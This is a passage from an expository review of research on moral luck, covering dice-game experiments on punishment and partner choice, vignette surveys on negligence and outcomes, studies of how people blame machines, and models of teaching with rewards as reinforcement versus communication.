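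Thirty pairs played this version. Fourteen responders considered both the die and the roll, 11 considered only the roll, and none considered only the die. The other five added $9 whatever happened. On average, responses were $4.29 lower after a selfish roll than after a fair one, and $1.47 lower when the roller had chosen the selfish die rather than the fair one. The responders seem to have understood the odds. When they had to guess which die the roller would pick, 28 of the 30 explained their guess by citing the die's most likely result.

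A selfish roll leaves the roller with $10 and the responder with nothing, so the responder may take money away just to make things more equal, rather than to blame or teach the roller. To measure this, the experimenters had another 30 pairs play with a single die that made all three splits equally likely, leaving the roller no choice to make. A selfish roll still lowered the response by $2.17, so inequality explains about half of the effect in the original game. Cushman and colleagues attribute the other half, $2.12, to the roller's partial control over the result.

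In a third group, rollers chose the split directly. A selfish split then lowered the response by $5.77, close to the sum of the separate estimates for inequality, control and intention.

Cushman and colleagues point out that the effect of control fits the teaching account. It would also fit a cruder tendency to hold people responsible for whatever follows from their choices. The experimenters found no such effect for good luck, since a generous roll raised the response by about $2.50 whether or not the roller had any control. They suggest that people feel no need to change behaviour that is already good enough. This explanation fits a theory of punishment as correction, but they proposed it after seeing the result.

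### Fining a partner or leaving one

Martin and Cushman used a smaller version of the game to compare punishment with partner choice. Their 117 students sat around a table in groups of four to twelve, separated by barriers, and nobody knew who was paired with whom. In each round, the roller had $4 to divide. The selfish die had a two-thirds chance of leaving the roller with all $4 and a one-third chance of giving each player $2. The fair die had the opposite odds.

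Half of the responders could add or subtract up to $2, again at no cost to themselves, and their choice took effect one time in twelve. The other half decided whether to play a second round with the same roller or a new one.

| Responders who | Adding or subtracting money (31) | Staying or switching (31) |
|---|---|---|
| Responded to the choice of die | 14 | 24 |
| Responded to the roll | 14 | 8 |
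| Did the same whatever happened | 12 | 3 |

Some people appear in both of the first two rows. Among responders who could add or subtract money, the choice of die and the result of the roll had equal effects of about 61 cents each (regression coefficients of 0.61). Among those who could switch partners, the choice of die had a large effect, while the result of the roll had a weak effect that might have been due to chance (p = 0.07).

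The most important comparison for the teaching account is between the 14 of 31 punishers and the eight of 31 partner-choosers who responded to the roll. A difference of this size could easily be chance (p = 0.18). The difference is clear if we leave out everyone who did the same thing in all four cases, since 14 of the remaining 19 punishers responded to the roll, against eight of the remaining 28 partner-choosers. But this leaves out 12 punishers and only three partner-choosers, which may make the two groups less comparable. Most of those 12 punishers gave the roller the full $2 every time, and one explained, "It didn't affect me, so why not be generous".

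Martin and Cushman also asked the rollers how they would have acted as responders. When these hypothetical answers are included, the difference is statistically significant with or without the people who never varied their response.

The two groups differed in more than the purpose of their response. Responders who could switch partners had a second round to play, so they had a reason to think about what the roller would do next. Responders who could add or subtract money had nothing at stake and no reason to think hard. Leaving someone may also be harsher than fining them. In *Costliness and Social Context Shape Punishment and Partner Rejection Decisions*, Szanton, Martin and colleagues (2024) used stories about colleagues who made too little effort, and varied how much each response would harm them. People were more willing to act when the colleague would lose less, but this effect was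 no stronger for punishment than for rejection.

The best support for the distinction comes from a larger experiment in *Ostracism and fines in a public goods game with accidental contributions*. Students at Indiana University played many rounds with four computer-controlled players. They were told beforehand that the others might be people or programs. Each player had 10 points and put some into a common pool, which grew by 60 per cent before everyone shared it equally. An accident raised or lowered each contribution by two to four points, and everyone saw both the intended and the actual amount.

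In this experiment, 351 students could fine other players, paying a quarter of a point for each point taken, or exclude them for free. Fines depended more on what players had actually contributed, and exclusions more on what they had meant to contribute. The analysis allowed for how much more the other player had earned, so a dislike of inequality doesn't explain the difference.

### Children and the broken mirror

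If punishment and partner choice use different mental processes, they may also develop at different ages. Martin, Leddy and colleagues tested this in *An Earlier Role for Intent in Children’s Partner Choice Versus Punishment*, using stories instead of money. In one, Jack tries to throw a baseball into its box but sneezes and breaks his mother's favourite mirror. In another, Cliff tries to break the mirror but sneezes, and the ball lands in the box. The 166 children, aged four to nine, said whether the boy's mother should take away his dessert, or whether another child should invite him to join a hockey team.

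Four- and five-year-olds wanted to punish accidents like Jack's about two thirds of the time. Eight- and nine-year-olds did so only about a third of the time, and they wanted to punish failed attempts like Cliff's almost nine times out of ten. When choosing team-mates, children in every age group tended to reject a child who had tried to do damage, but no age group reliably rejected one who had done it by accident. Martin and colleagues conclude that intentions influence partner choice at an earlier age than they influence punishment.

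The evidence has some weaknesses. The order of the questions affected the answers, so the researchers used only the first half of each child's responses. The youngest children also did not reliably reject a child who had done damage on purpose. This is odd if they were choosing partners by intention, though the group may have been too small to show a reliable preference.

If punishing accidents is a useful way to teach, it is also unclear why children do it less as they get older. Perhaps older children are better at telling which accidents the other child could have avoided. Or perhaps young children find it hard to take intentions into account when something has been broken.

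### Punishing somebody who chose well

Martin and Cushman concede that punishing a roller who picked the fair die teaches nothing useful and may even discourage fairness. Their game also meets neither of the conditions under which punishing outcomes makes most sense for a teacher. The responder can see the die, so the roller can't fake a fair choice, and the odds are on the instruction sheet, so nobody has to wait for the result to learn which choice is better.

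Over many rounds, punishing rolls would still push rollers in the right direction, because the selfish die produces selfish splits twice as often. We can use the average responses to work out how strongly. The 61 cents that depended on the roll would favour the fair die by

61 × (2/3 − 1/3) ≈ 20 cents per round

if every addition and subtraction took effect. The 61 cents that depended on the die would favour the fair die by the full 61 cents. A responder who moved all the money from the roll to the die would therefore give the roller a stronger incentive and a steadier signal. The selfish die earns the roller an extra 67 cents per round on average, so punishing both the die and the roll would be just enough to make the fair die worth choosing, while punishing the roll alone would not. With responses enforced only one time in twelve, the incentive shrank to about 7 cents, and 23 of the 28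 rollers in this group picked the selfish die.

Martin and Cushman's reply, that a generally useful impulse misfires here, is testable only if it rules out some results.

One such result would be that people punish bad outcomes just as much when the other person could not have prevented them. The last experiment in *Ostracism and fines*, with 258 students, seems to show this, although the 2009 game seemed to show otherwise. In one version, accidents added or subtracted up to four points, so players could protect the group by contributing more than they needed to. In the other, a random number replaced half of the contributions, so players could do nothing to prevent a low contribution when theirs was replaced. Fines depended on actual contributions about equally in both versions.

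The two findings are compatible if the impulse to punish depends only on whether the other person made some choice. In the 2009 game without control, rollers made no choice, while players in the random version still chose an amount, which took effect half the time. But an impulse this crude would be a poor guide to who can learn from punishment.

The account would also be in doubt if people ignored outcomes in repeated games, where they can teach their partners. Martin and Cushman discuss a study that found something like this. In the study, people played a repeated prisoner's dilemma, where each player does better by defecting but both do better if they cooperate, and chance sometimes changed their moves. Players responded overwhelmingly to what their partners had intended. Martin and Cushman suggest that they were treating the game as a way of choosing partners, which makes some sense,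 since refusing to cooperate is a little like leaving. But if responding to intentions is itself the sign that people are choosing partners, no such result could count against the account.

Another test of whether punishment is a blind impulse is whether people keep punishing when it isn't working. In the last experiment of *Ostracism and fines*, some of the computer-controlled players contributed more after a fine and others never changed. Students tended to exclude the players who never changed and to fine the ones who did. For example, when a player meant to contribute one point, actually contributed two and finished the round eight points ahead of the student, the estimated chance of exclusion was about 25 percentage points lower if the player was one who responded to fines than if the player never changed. The chance of a fine, if the player wasn't excluded, was about 17 percentage points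 higher.

People used fines more on players who learn than on stubborn ones, though the effect was clear for only a minority of the combinations of contributions and earnings. This supports one part of the misfire reply, that fines are for teaching, but counts against another, that the impulse to fine is blind. If people can see that a fine is wasted on a stubborn player, they might also be expected to see that it is wasted on somebody who has already picked the fair die.

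### Blaming an agent for a lottery

Economists have found a purer case of blame for luck. In *Why Blame?* (Gurdal, Miller and Rustichini, 2013), an agent chose between a lottery and a safe payment on behalf of another person, the principal. The experimenters then rolled a die in public to settle the lottery, even if the agent had chosen the safe payment. The principal had up to $15 of the experimenters' money to share between the agent and another agent picked at random. In all, 554 students took part in the main experiment and its variants, and no pair met more than once in the main experiment.

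Principals gave their agent less when the option the agent had turned down would have paid more. They did this even when the agent had chosen the safe payment and the lottery happened to win. In that case the toss changed nobody's earnings, so inequality can't explain the response. The second agent helps rule out the possibility that disappointed principals are less generous to everyone.

Gurdal and colleagues explain this behaviour by comparing it to how employers pay for results when they cannot see effort. If the promise of a bonus makes a worker try hard, the employer knows that a bad result was bad luck, but still has to withhold the bonus, because a bonus paid regardless of results would give the worker no reason to try. Punishing someone known to be blameless can therefore make sense. In the experiment, the agent's choice was visible, so there was no need to reward or punish based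 on results. Gurdal and colleagues suggest, following an idea of the economist Roger Myerson, that people in an unfamiliar situation act as they would in a similar, familiar one.

The University of Melbourne's *Why Blame?*, a summary for general readers, gives the example of a risky venture that pays $30 instead of nothing. Such a venture was often more promising than it looked, and an agent who turned it down may not have been paying attention.

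This reply also treats the punishment as a misfire, but of a habit suited to hidden effort, which people could have acquired at work or in school. It explains the punishment of an unlucky roller about as well as an evolved impulse to teach does. Practice might help tell the two explanations apart, since people should be able to unlearn a habit. Gurdal and colleagues found that the blame persisted when they increased the number of rounds from 10 to 25 and when they made blaming costly to the principal. This is only slight evidence against a habit, because 25 rounds gives people little time to unlearn one.

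Blaming people for luck may not improve their behaviour. In Brownback and Kuhn's *Understanding outcome bias* (2019), principals judged agents whose effort they could observe perfectly. Luck still influenced the principals' judgments, which weakened the agents' incentive to make an effort. One would expect this when a teacher who can already see a learner's effort also responds to luck. Having independent third parties judge the agents did not solve the problem. Letting principals choose whether to learn about luck did not help either, because they did not avoid the information. When agents controlled the information, they used it to reduce their own punishments.

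In some situations the lesson may be wrong even on average. Loewenfeld (2025), in *Outcome bias and risk taking in a principal agent setting*, set out a plan to test whether bonuses based on luck can encourage agents to make worse choices, and whether agents see this coming. A made-up example shows how it could happen. Suppose that one roll of a die settles two lotteries:

| Roll | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
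|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery A pays | $7 | $1 | $2 | $3 | $4 | $5 |
| Lottery B pays | $1 | $2 | $3 | $4 | $5 | $6 |

Lottery A is better than lottery B because their prizes are equally likely and identical except that A's top prize is $7 and B's is $6. Yet B pays more on five rolls out of six. A principal who gives a bonus whenever the agent's choice beats the alternative will therefore reward choosing B five times as often as choosing A. Loewenfeld's model predicts this sort of mistake when the worse option is more likely to pay more. That is not the case with Martin and Cushman's dice, so punishing partners for their rolls would at least favour the right die.

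### Only one round

The teaching account is about people who deal with each other repeatedly, but the two dice games measured punishment in a single anonymous round. Martin and Cushman also tried a version in which punishers would play a second round with the same roller. Almost all the punishers stopped rewarding and punishing, and said afterwards that they feared the roller would retaliate. This is a problem for the account, because people held back in the one version where they could have benefited from teaching their partner. Perhaps friends and colleagues punish each other more readily than strangers in a laboratory do, but the experiment cannot show whether this is true.

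With only one round, we also can't tell whether the punishment would have taught anybody anything. The dice games do hint at what influences people, since about half of Martin and Cushman's rollers picked the fair die when the responder could leave them, compared with fewer than a fifth when the responder could add or subtract money. This may be because people dislike rejection, or because a small and unlikely fine made them think about money instead of fairness. Either way, the threat of leaving can also change a partner's behaviour, so partner choice and partner control are harder to separate in life than in the theory.

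It is also hard to generalize from these games to prison sentences. The "punishment" was often just a smaller gift, and the worst outcome was missing out on a few dollars. Also, nobody can roll a die carelessly, whereas Hal and Peter could both have left their cars at the bar.

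## Surveys: do people blame the outcome or the carelessness?

Surveys based on short stories can include carelessness, injury and prison, which dice games leave out. These surveys measure what punishment people think someone deserves, not whether that punishment would teach anyone anything.

### Wrong acts and punishable acts

Cushman's 2008 study used eight stories. In one, Jenny is welding a sculpture while her partner holds the metal. Jenny may or may not expect the heat to burn her partner's hand, and may or may not want it to. The partner then either gets burned or happens to let go in time. Combining these three facts gives eight versions of each story. Separate groups of 160 people rated how wrong Jenny's behaviour was, how permissible it was, how much blame she deserved, or how much punishment she deserved. The table shows how much of the variation between versions each fact explained.

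| Judgment | Belief | Desire | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongness | 62% | 21% | 3% |
| Permissibility | 63% | 21% | 3% |
| Blame | 50% | 13% | 22% |
| Punishment | 38% | 30% | 20% |

The outcome hardly affected whether people thought Jenny had acted wrongly, but it explained about a fifth of the variation in blame and punishment. Jenny's beliefs mattered more than the outcome for all four questions. The percentages describe the average rating of each version. They would be lower for individual answers, because averaging removes most of the disagreement between people.

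Cushman proposes that people judge in two ways at once. They start from the harm and look for whoever caused it, and they also start from the act and examine the person's state of mind. Judgments of wrongness depend on the state of mind, while blame and punishment also depend on whether the person caused harm.

Cushman tested this with a story about a runner who sprinkles poppy seeds on a rival's salad, wrongly believing that the rival is fatally allergic to them. In one version the rival is unharmed. In the other the rival dies, but from an allergy to hazelnuts that were already in the salad. The runner's act and intention are the same in both versions, and he causes no harm in either. Yet 34.5 per cent of people gave the runner no punishment when the rival died, compared with 19.5 per cent when the rival was unharmed. In a second sample the figures were 45 and 16 per cent. Cushman's explanation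 is that people who hear of a death look for its cause, and many stop looking once they find the hazelnuts.

The result supports the idea of two processes, but it fits the teaching account badly. A failed poisoner needs the same lesson whether or not hazelnuts happen to kill his victim, so here people's search for the cause of the harm gets in the way of teaching.

### The doctor who had a choice

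Lack of intent may be one reason people excuse harm that a person couldn't control, but it can't be the only one. Martin and Cushman (2016), in *Why we forgive what can't be controlled*, discuss Charles Whitman, who killed his wife and mother in 1966 and then shot passersby from a clock tower. An autopsy found a brain tumour. Whitman had planned the killings carefully, so anyone who excuses him because of the tumour can't be doing so because he lacked intent. Perhaps they feel that the tumour, rather than Whitman, caused the deaths.

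To separate intention from causation, Martin and Cushman wrote stories in which somebody acts well but has bad luck. They recruited 731 people for their first experiment. In one story, a doctor can treat a patient's hearing problem in two ways, one with a 66 per cent chance of full recovery and the other with 33 per cent. If the patient doesn't recover, the doctor can publish a prestigious paper, which gives him a selfish reason to choose the worse treatment. He uses the better treatment, but the patient doesn't recover. In one version he chooses it freely, while in the other he has to use it because the patient is allergic to the alternative.

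The doctor who chose freely has shown good intentions, and nobody knows what the other doctor would have done. Across these stories, people rated the character of the person who had a choice as better but still punished that person more severely. Martin and Cushman traced the extra punishment to how much people thought the person had caused the harm, not how much they thought the person had intended it.

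The teaching account predicts part of this. Punishing a doctor who had no alternative can't improve his choices, so judgments of punishment should differ from judgments of character, and they do. But the doctor with a choice had already made the best one. Punishing him could only encourage him to choose worse next time, which is the same mistake as punishing a partner who picked the fair die. People seem to consider whether somebody could have acted differently without considering whether that would have been better.

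### Two children in a leaf pile

Luck has a much larger effect in another story that Martin and Cushman used, which the magazine Nautilus traces to a real accident. *They Should Have Known Better* (Nobes and Martin, 2021) gives the text and the results. Cynthia is driving her two brothers home when they see a very large pile of leaves at the side of the road. The younger brother asks her to drive through it, and she does. Two children are hiding in the leaves, and the car kills them. Of the people who read this version, 94 per cent wanted to punish Cynthia, and the average sentence was one to three years in prison. When the pile contained only large sticks, 85 per cent gave her no punishment.

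Nobes and Martin suspected that readers were filling a gap in the story, which doesn't mention how careful Cynthia was. Readers who learn that two children died may assume she was driving too fast or should have known that children might hide in leaves. They would then be punishing her for carelessness, even though they seem to be punishing her for bad luck.

To test this, Nobes and Martin varied Cynthia's negligence as well as the outcome, in two experiments with 343 and 341 people. Some people read the original story. In other versions, Cynthia should have been aware of the risk or, in the first experiment only, knew about it and ignored it. In a version without negligence, she drove into the leaves to prevent a car accident. People rated her punishment, blame and negligence from 0 to 10, and in the second experiment also how wrong she was.

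Readers of the original story rated Cynthia about as negligent as did readers of the version that described her as negligent. This suggests that when a story leaves out how careful somebody was, people tend to assume carelessness.

The next table gives each effect's size as partial eta squared, the share of variation a factor explains after setting aside what the other factors explain.

| Judgment | Effect of outcome | Effect of negligence |
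|---|---|---|
| Punishment, first experiment | 0.56 | 0.15 |
| Punishment, second experiment | 0.55 | 0.26 |
| Blame, first experiment | 0.02 | 0.31 |
| Blame, second experiment | 0.07 | 0.48 |
| Wrongness, second experiment | 0.11 | 0.39 |

Blame depended mainly on negligence. The outcome had a small effect, mostly because people rated Cynthia as more negligent when the children died. This conflicts with Cushman's finding that outcomes affect blame about as much as they affect punishment.

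Punishment was different. In the first experiment, the children's deaths raised it by 5.35 points out of 10. Only 0.64 of those points came through people rating Cynthia as more negligent, and 4.54 remained after allowing for how negligent, causally responsible and ill-intentioned they thought she was. The pattern was clearer in how many people wanted to send her to jail.

| Story | First experiment | Second experiment |
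|---|---|---|
| Negligent or reckless, children killed | 71 of 89 | 50 of 60 |
| Not negligent, children killed | 14 of 41 | 10 of 57 |
| Negligent or reckless, only sticks | 4 of 84 | none |

Most people wanted severe punishment only when Cynthia was careless and the children died. This is closer to Nagel's suggestion that fault and harm multiply than to Cushman's finding that they add.

In the version without negligence, Cynthia has to drive into the leaves to prevent an accident. She has little choice, like the doctor with only one treatment, and people may excuse her for that reason rather than because she was careful. A version in which she stops to check the leaves but fails to see the children would separate the two explanations.

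Nobes and Martin conclude that moral luck is largely the good luck of careless people who escape punishment. This is a serious fault if punishment is meant to teach people to be careful, because most careless driving harms nobody and so tends to go unpunished.

### A burglar or a boyfriend

The effect of luck on punishment can also be much smaller. In *Moral luck and the roles of outcome and negligence in moral judgments*, Nobes, Panagiotaki and Martin (2023) reused a story that Mark Alicke and a colleague had published in 1989. Peter Garmess comes home early, hears noises upstairs and kills a man in his daughter's bedroom. In one version the man is a burglar, and in another he is the daughter's boyfriend, who has come to collect some of her things. The researchers varied Garmess's negligence by having him use either a gun or a baseball bat.

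In the first experiment, 300 people rated punishment two points out of ten higher for killing the boyfriend than for killing the burglar. Higher ratings of negligence accounted for 1.66 of those points. The remaining direct effect, 0.31 points, could easily be due to chance.

But a burglar's death is also a serious harm, so these two outcomes differ less than dead children and broken sticks. So in a second experiment, with 241 people, the burglar escaped unharmed. Some people also read a version in which Garmess was unarmed and only called out, which startled the man into falling down the stairs. The outcome now had a large effect on punishment (a partial eta squared of 0.41) and a smaller one on blame (0.15). Each extra point of severity raised punishment by 0.44 points, and just over half of this effect was direct. But when Garmess was unarmed, the boyfriend's death made no clear difference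 to how much people punished Garmess.

These calculations assume that people first decide how negligent somebody was and then how much to blame or punish them. Alicke and his colleagues argue that people do the reverse, condemning somebody because of a bad outcome and then calling them negligent to justify it. Nobes and colleagues reply that negligence must influence people's judgments, because changing Garmess's weapon changed those judgments. This shows that negligence matters, but not that the outcome affects blame through negligence, so the studies may exaggerate how much of the outcome's effect negligence explains. The direct effect on punishment is less vulnerable to this objection, because people's ratings of negligence could not account for it.

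### Seeing one case or both

Careless people have more accidents, so it is reasonable to suspect carelessness after an accident, but less so when the story already gives all the relevant facts. In *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (1988), Jonathan Baron and John Hershey had students read about medical decisions and gambles, and gave them all the information that the person deciding had. The students rated the thinking behind a decision as better when the decision had turned out well, even though those who gave an opinion on the matter said they should not take outcomes into account.

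People may find it easier to follow this principle when they can compare a lucky person with an unlucky one. *No luck for moral luck* (Kneer and Machery, 2019) tested this with a story about two mothers. Anna runs a bath for her two-year-old son, tells him to stand beside it and leaves for five minutes to answer the phone. When she comes back, he has drowned. Beth does the same, but her son is still standing where she left him. In one experiment 196 people read about only one of the mothers, and in another 95 read about both.

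People who read only about Anna judged her more harshly than people who read only about Beth judged Beth. But across Kneer and Machery's experiments, the vast majority of those who saw both cases judged the two agents equally blameworthy and their acts equally wrong. The outcome affected judgments of punishment more than the other judgments.

Kneer and Machery attribute the difference between the single cases to judgments of probability. People who know that a child drowned think the drowning was more likely, and so judge the mother more negligent. This could be ordinary hindsight bias or sensible use of evidence about how dangerous the bath was. But Kneer and Machery point out that law and ethics define negligence by how probable the harm was when the person acted. Even if it is rational to revise the estimate afterwards, this does not make it rational to judge Anna more negligent than Beth.

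The answers from people who saw both cases matter most for the philosophical puzzle, which is about whether to treat like cases alike, though some of these people may have rated the two mothers equally just to look consistent. The teaching account depends more on the answers from people who saw one case. A parent or judge can seldom compare the person in front of them with someone who was equally careless but luckier, so learners mostly experience judgments of single cases.

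### Punishing a failure of thought

If people often punish carelessness, the teaching account has to explain how that could help. People don't choose to forget a danger, and punishment is supposed to be useless for behaviour that people can't control. Sarin and Cushman (2024) argue in *One thought too few* that punishment can change what comes to mind even if the person makes no choice.

Suppose a driver opens her car door without thinking of cyclists, and a cyclist who has to swerve shouts at her. Sarin and Cushman (2022) set out an earlier version of the account, in which knowledge comes to mind when it is valuable for the task at hand, and rewards and punishments change that value. After the shouting, the thought of cyclists has a higher value for the task of getting out of a car, so the driver is more likely to think of them the next time she opens the door.

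This makes the teaching account's idea of control more precise. A person has control in this sense if punishment can change what they do next time, even if they could not have chosen differently this time. By this standard, it makes sense to punish someone for forgetting but not for having a seizure.

Sarin and Cushman had already reported some evidence from three studies in their 2017 paper. People punished negligence whether or not it did any harm, and they punished negligent people who caused no harm more than careful people who did. They judged the punishment of harmful negligence successful only if it made the person stop being negligent, and not if the harm stopped for some other reason.

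These results fit teaching better than they fit punishment for outcomes, but they conflict with the answers about the leaf pile, where people were more likely to jail Cynthia for killing the children without negligence than for carelessly hitting sticks. Perhaps people want to scold all carelessness but keep jail for carelessness that kills. In Nobes and Martin's first experiment, negligence slightly raised punishment even when there were only sticks in the pile, but a scale that runs up to many years in prison is a poor measure of whether people would scold somebody.

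People may also treat some kinds of forgetting as worse than others. *Varieties of Negligence* (2026) proposes that judgments of negligence depend on how the person failed to think, such as whether they lacked diligence. The teaching account would predict harsher treatment where punishment is more likely to help, so it should matter whether a driver never bothers to look for cyclists or missed one because a child screamed in the back seat.

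Fear of retaliation may be a simpler reason why people consider states of mind before punishing. Kupfer and colleagues point out that blame and punishment harm their targets and can provoke retaliation, whereas praise carries little risk. They suggest that people therefore scrutinize mental states more when they blame than when they praise, and that praise depends more on actions and results. If so, people might hesitate to punish an innocent mistake even if they have no interest in teaching.

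### Accidents in other societies

Most of these surveys asked people in Britain or the United States. Nobes and colleagues discuss a story from two cross-cultural studies, in which a man at a crowded party trips and accidentally hits a seated stranger in the face, badly bruising his eye. The Yasawans of Fiji judged accidental harm more severely than failed attempts to do harm, and the researchers concluded that Yasawans judge more by outcomes than by intentions.

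Nobes and colleagues suggest that Yasawans may instead be especially strict about carelessness, since a guest at a crowded party ought to look where he is going. This would explain why they are harder on accidents, but not why they are easier on failed attempts, which should look bad to anyone who cares much about intentions. Researchers could test this by adding a version of the story in which the man was clearly being careful.

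What people consider careless may differ even between Britain and North America. In an earlier Canadian study of the Garmess story, the victim's identity affected blame only when Garmess used a gun, while in an American study it affected blame whether he used a gun or a bat. Among the mainly British participants in the first experiment by Nobes and colleagues, it mattered more when he used a bat. Nobes and colleagues think attitudes to weapons may be part of the reason. The United States has over 100 guns per 100 people and Britain about five, and people in Britain who keep a baseball bat rarely keep it for playing baseball.

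### Error or vindication

If people judge by results only because of hindsight or mistaken guesses about carelessness, philosophers can explain moral luck away and keep the control principle. Kneer and Machery take this position on blame and wrongness, arguing that the puzzle doesn't arise because most people who compare the two cases don't blame the unlucky person more. They also cite earlier surveys in which 63 to 90 per cent of people rejected moral luck as a general principle.

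The outcome's effect on punishment is harder to explain by perceived negligence, because most of it remained in the leaf-pile experiments after Nobes and Martin allowed for negligence. People may have been repeating what they knew of the law, which punishes a death on the road more than a near miss, but that would not explain why the law does so.

Some philosophers and psychologists think the practice is justified. Victor Kumar argues in *Empirical Vindication of Moral Luck* that moral luck is real, and defends it partly by its consequences, drawing on research into how punishment works. *The Adaptive Logic of Moral Luck* argues that moral luck serves an adaptive purpose. But a habit that helped our ancestors may not help us, and even a useful punishment may be more than somebody deserves. Cushman himself told the Harvard Gazette (2009) that people should consider whether it might be fairer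 to focus on intent.

The surveys also make the argument from usefulness harder to defend. Punishing outcomes is most useful when nobody can tell how careful a person was. But luck had a very large effect on Cynthia's punishment even when the story made clear that she was negligent. If people were punishing her to teach her, they could have punished her for hitting the sticks too.

Michael Otsuka defends moral luck on grounds of fairness instead. As Nobes and Martin explain, he distinguishes between bad luck people can't avoid and bad luck they choose to risk. If two people play roulette and one loses a fortune, we don't think it unfair, because both chose to play. Careless drivers also take a gamble, and Otsuka thinks it is fair to blame and punish those who cause harm.

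This fits the answers about the leaf pile well, since most people wanted severe punishment only when Cynthia had taken a needless risk and lost. But roulette players know and accept the stakes when they bet, whereas the law sets the stakes for careless drivers. It could give every careless driver the same moderate penalty instead of ruining the few who hit somebody. Otsuka's comparison shows that unequal results can be fair under rules that people have accepted, but it doesn't show that these are the right rules.

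### Blaming machines

People might rely more on outcomes when they judge a machine, because it is less obvious what a machine intended or should have thought of. César Hidalgo and colleagues found evidence of this in *How Humans Judge Machines* (2021). They gave Americans dozens of stories in which either a person or a machine did the same thing, and concluded that people judge humans by their intentions and machines by their outcomes. In one story, a tsunami is approaching a town, and either a politician or an algorithm tries to save everybody instead of choosing a safer plan that would certainly save half. When the attempt failed, people judged the algorithm more harshly than the politician.

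People also judge machines by whether they made a mistake. Edmond Awad and colleagues, in *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (2020), described crashes in which a car controlled jointly by a human and a machine killed a pedestrian. When only one of them had made an error, people blamed that one more, whether human or machine. When both had, people blamed the machine less. The pedestrian died in every version, so the differences in blame came from who had made a mistake. In the tsunami story nobody makes an obvious mistake, which may be why the outcome counted more against the algorithm.

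## Teaching experiments: reinforcement or message?

In 2012, Cushman proposed using dice and darts to test whether punishing accidents teaches people anything. Experimenters would punish some learners for the outcomes of their actions and others for their intentions, then compare how quickly the two groups learned. According to the proposal as reproduced on Grantome, Cushman expected the results to settle how best to punish, and perhaps to explain how people actually do it.

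The project's final report describes only studies of how people punish and judge others. The tests Martin summarises in his dissertation, *The Adaptive Logic of Moral Luck*, also concern punishers rather than learners. Neither work shows that people learn better when punished for their accidents than for their intentions, which is the evidence the teaching account most needs.

A game of darts, again with made-up numbers, shows why the answer is hard to guess. The board is half red and half blue. The teacher wants the player to avoid red but can't tell her so. The player aims at each half equally often, and her dart lands in the intended half 70% of the time. The teacher can punish either the darts that land on red or the darts she aimed at red. The player may attribute a penalty either to where the dart landed or to where she aimed. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often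 red seems to her to bring a penalty than blue.

| | Player thinks about where the dart landed | Player thinks about where she aimed |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher punishes darts that land on red | 100 | 40 |
| Teacher punishes darts aimed at red | 40 | 100 |

If both of them attend to the same thing, red always brings a penalty and blue never does. If they don't, red seems to bring a penalty 70 per cent of the time and blue 30 per cent, so the player needs many more throws to learn the rule.

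Punishing accidents would therefore teach better if learners tend to connect a punishment with the last thing they saw happen, such as a dart landing on red. But a learner who interprets the punishment, trying to work out what the teacher objects to, could adapt to either kind of teacher, which would weaken the case for punishing accidents.

### Two kinds of learner

Cushman took up this question with the psychologist Mark Ho and others, mostly by studying teachers. *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of Alex, a two-year-old whose parents hug him and give him candy when he first uses the toilet. Alex might conclude that using the toilet is a good way to get candy, or that it must be correct because his parents gave him candy for it. His parents' choice of rewards should depend on which conclusion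 they expect him to draw. According to the communicative account, rewards and punishments work in the second way, as messages whose meaning the learner infers.

Ho and colleagues describe both kinds of learner mathematically. The teacher responds to each action with feedback, a number between −1 (a strong punishment) and +1 (a strong reward). A *reward-maximising* learner tries to collect as much of this as possible over time:

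value of an action = feedback now + γ × value of the best action available next

The discount rate, γ, is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much weight the learner gives to later feedback. Most reinforcement learning research is about this type of learner, which can be model-free or model-based.

An *action-signalling* learner treats feedback as evidence about the target policy, the behaviour that the teacher wants. It starts with some idea of how likely each possible target is and updates this by Bayes's rule:

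probability of a target after the feedback ∝ probability of the target before × probability of that feedback if this were the target

Suppose a dog thinks its owner is equally likely to want it to walk on the path or on the lawn. It expects praise for nine in ten correct steps and one in ten incorrect ones. If the owner praises a step on the path, the probability the dog gives to the owner wanting the path rises from 50 to 90 per cent, and a second word of praise raises it to about 99. After that the dog has little more to learn from praise, and it doesn't seek praise for its own sake.

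In a simple task, the two learners behave alike. Ho and colleagues point out that if a teacher is training somebody to press a particular lever once, nobody can tell whether the reward is an incentive or a signal. The same is true of the responder's fine in the dice games, because the roller makes only one choice.

### Looping for biscuits

The two kinds of learner can behave very differently in a task with several steps. Ho and colleagues imagine a dog, Fido, whose owner wants him to walk along a path and into the house. She gives him a biscuit for every step towards the house and nothing for a step away from it. If Fido takes the biscuits as messages, he learns to walk to the house and go in.

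If he just wants biscuits, he faces a choice at the last tile before the door. Going in earns one more biscuit, and then the training is over. Stepping back earns nothing, but it lets him step forward again for another biscuit, and he can repeat this forever. Since he gets a biscuit on every second step, the loop is worth

γ + γ³ + γ⁵ + … = γ / (1 − γ²)

biscuits to him. With γ at 0.9 this comes to about 4.7, so he walks back and forth and never enters the house. The loop is worth more than the last biscuit whenever γ is above about 0.62. If Fido cares less than that about the future, he takes the biscuit at the door.

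Computer scientists call this a *positive reward cycle*, a sequence of actions that brings the learner back to where it started with a net gain. The owner could prevent it by giving Fido biscuits only when he enters the house, or by punishing each step back at least as strongly as she rewards each step forward. A teacher who thinks of feedback as reinforcement ought to do one of these once the dog begins to loop, if not before, but a teacher who thinks of it as a message has no need to.

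### Training virtual dogs

Ho, Littman and colleagues (2015), in *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments*, tested which kind of teacher people are. They built a virtual yard of nine tiles, with a garden and a path leading to a house, and asked people to teach dogs to reach the house by staying on the path and out of the garden. They chose dogs because most people are familiar with them but are unlikely to credit them with sophisticated thought.

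In the first experiment, 39 people recruited online trained 24 dogs. Each dog made one move, and together the dogs made every possible move in the yard. After each move, the trainer chose a response on a sliding scale from a mild electric shock to a few treats, with scolding, doing nothing and praise in between.

The yard contained a possible loop. From the bottom left corner, a dog could take two steps up the path and one to the right, then two steps down through the garden and one to the left, back to where it began. A trainer who praised the four moves along or onto the path and scolded the two moves in the garden, all at half strength, would give the dog

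4 × 0.5 − 2 × 0.5 = +1

for each lap. The trainers' average was +1.20, and 36 of the 39 gave a positive total. A dog that wanted to maximise reward would have done well to keep going round.

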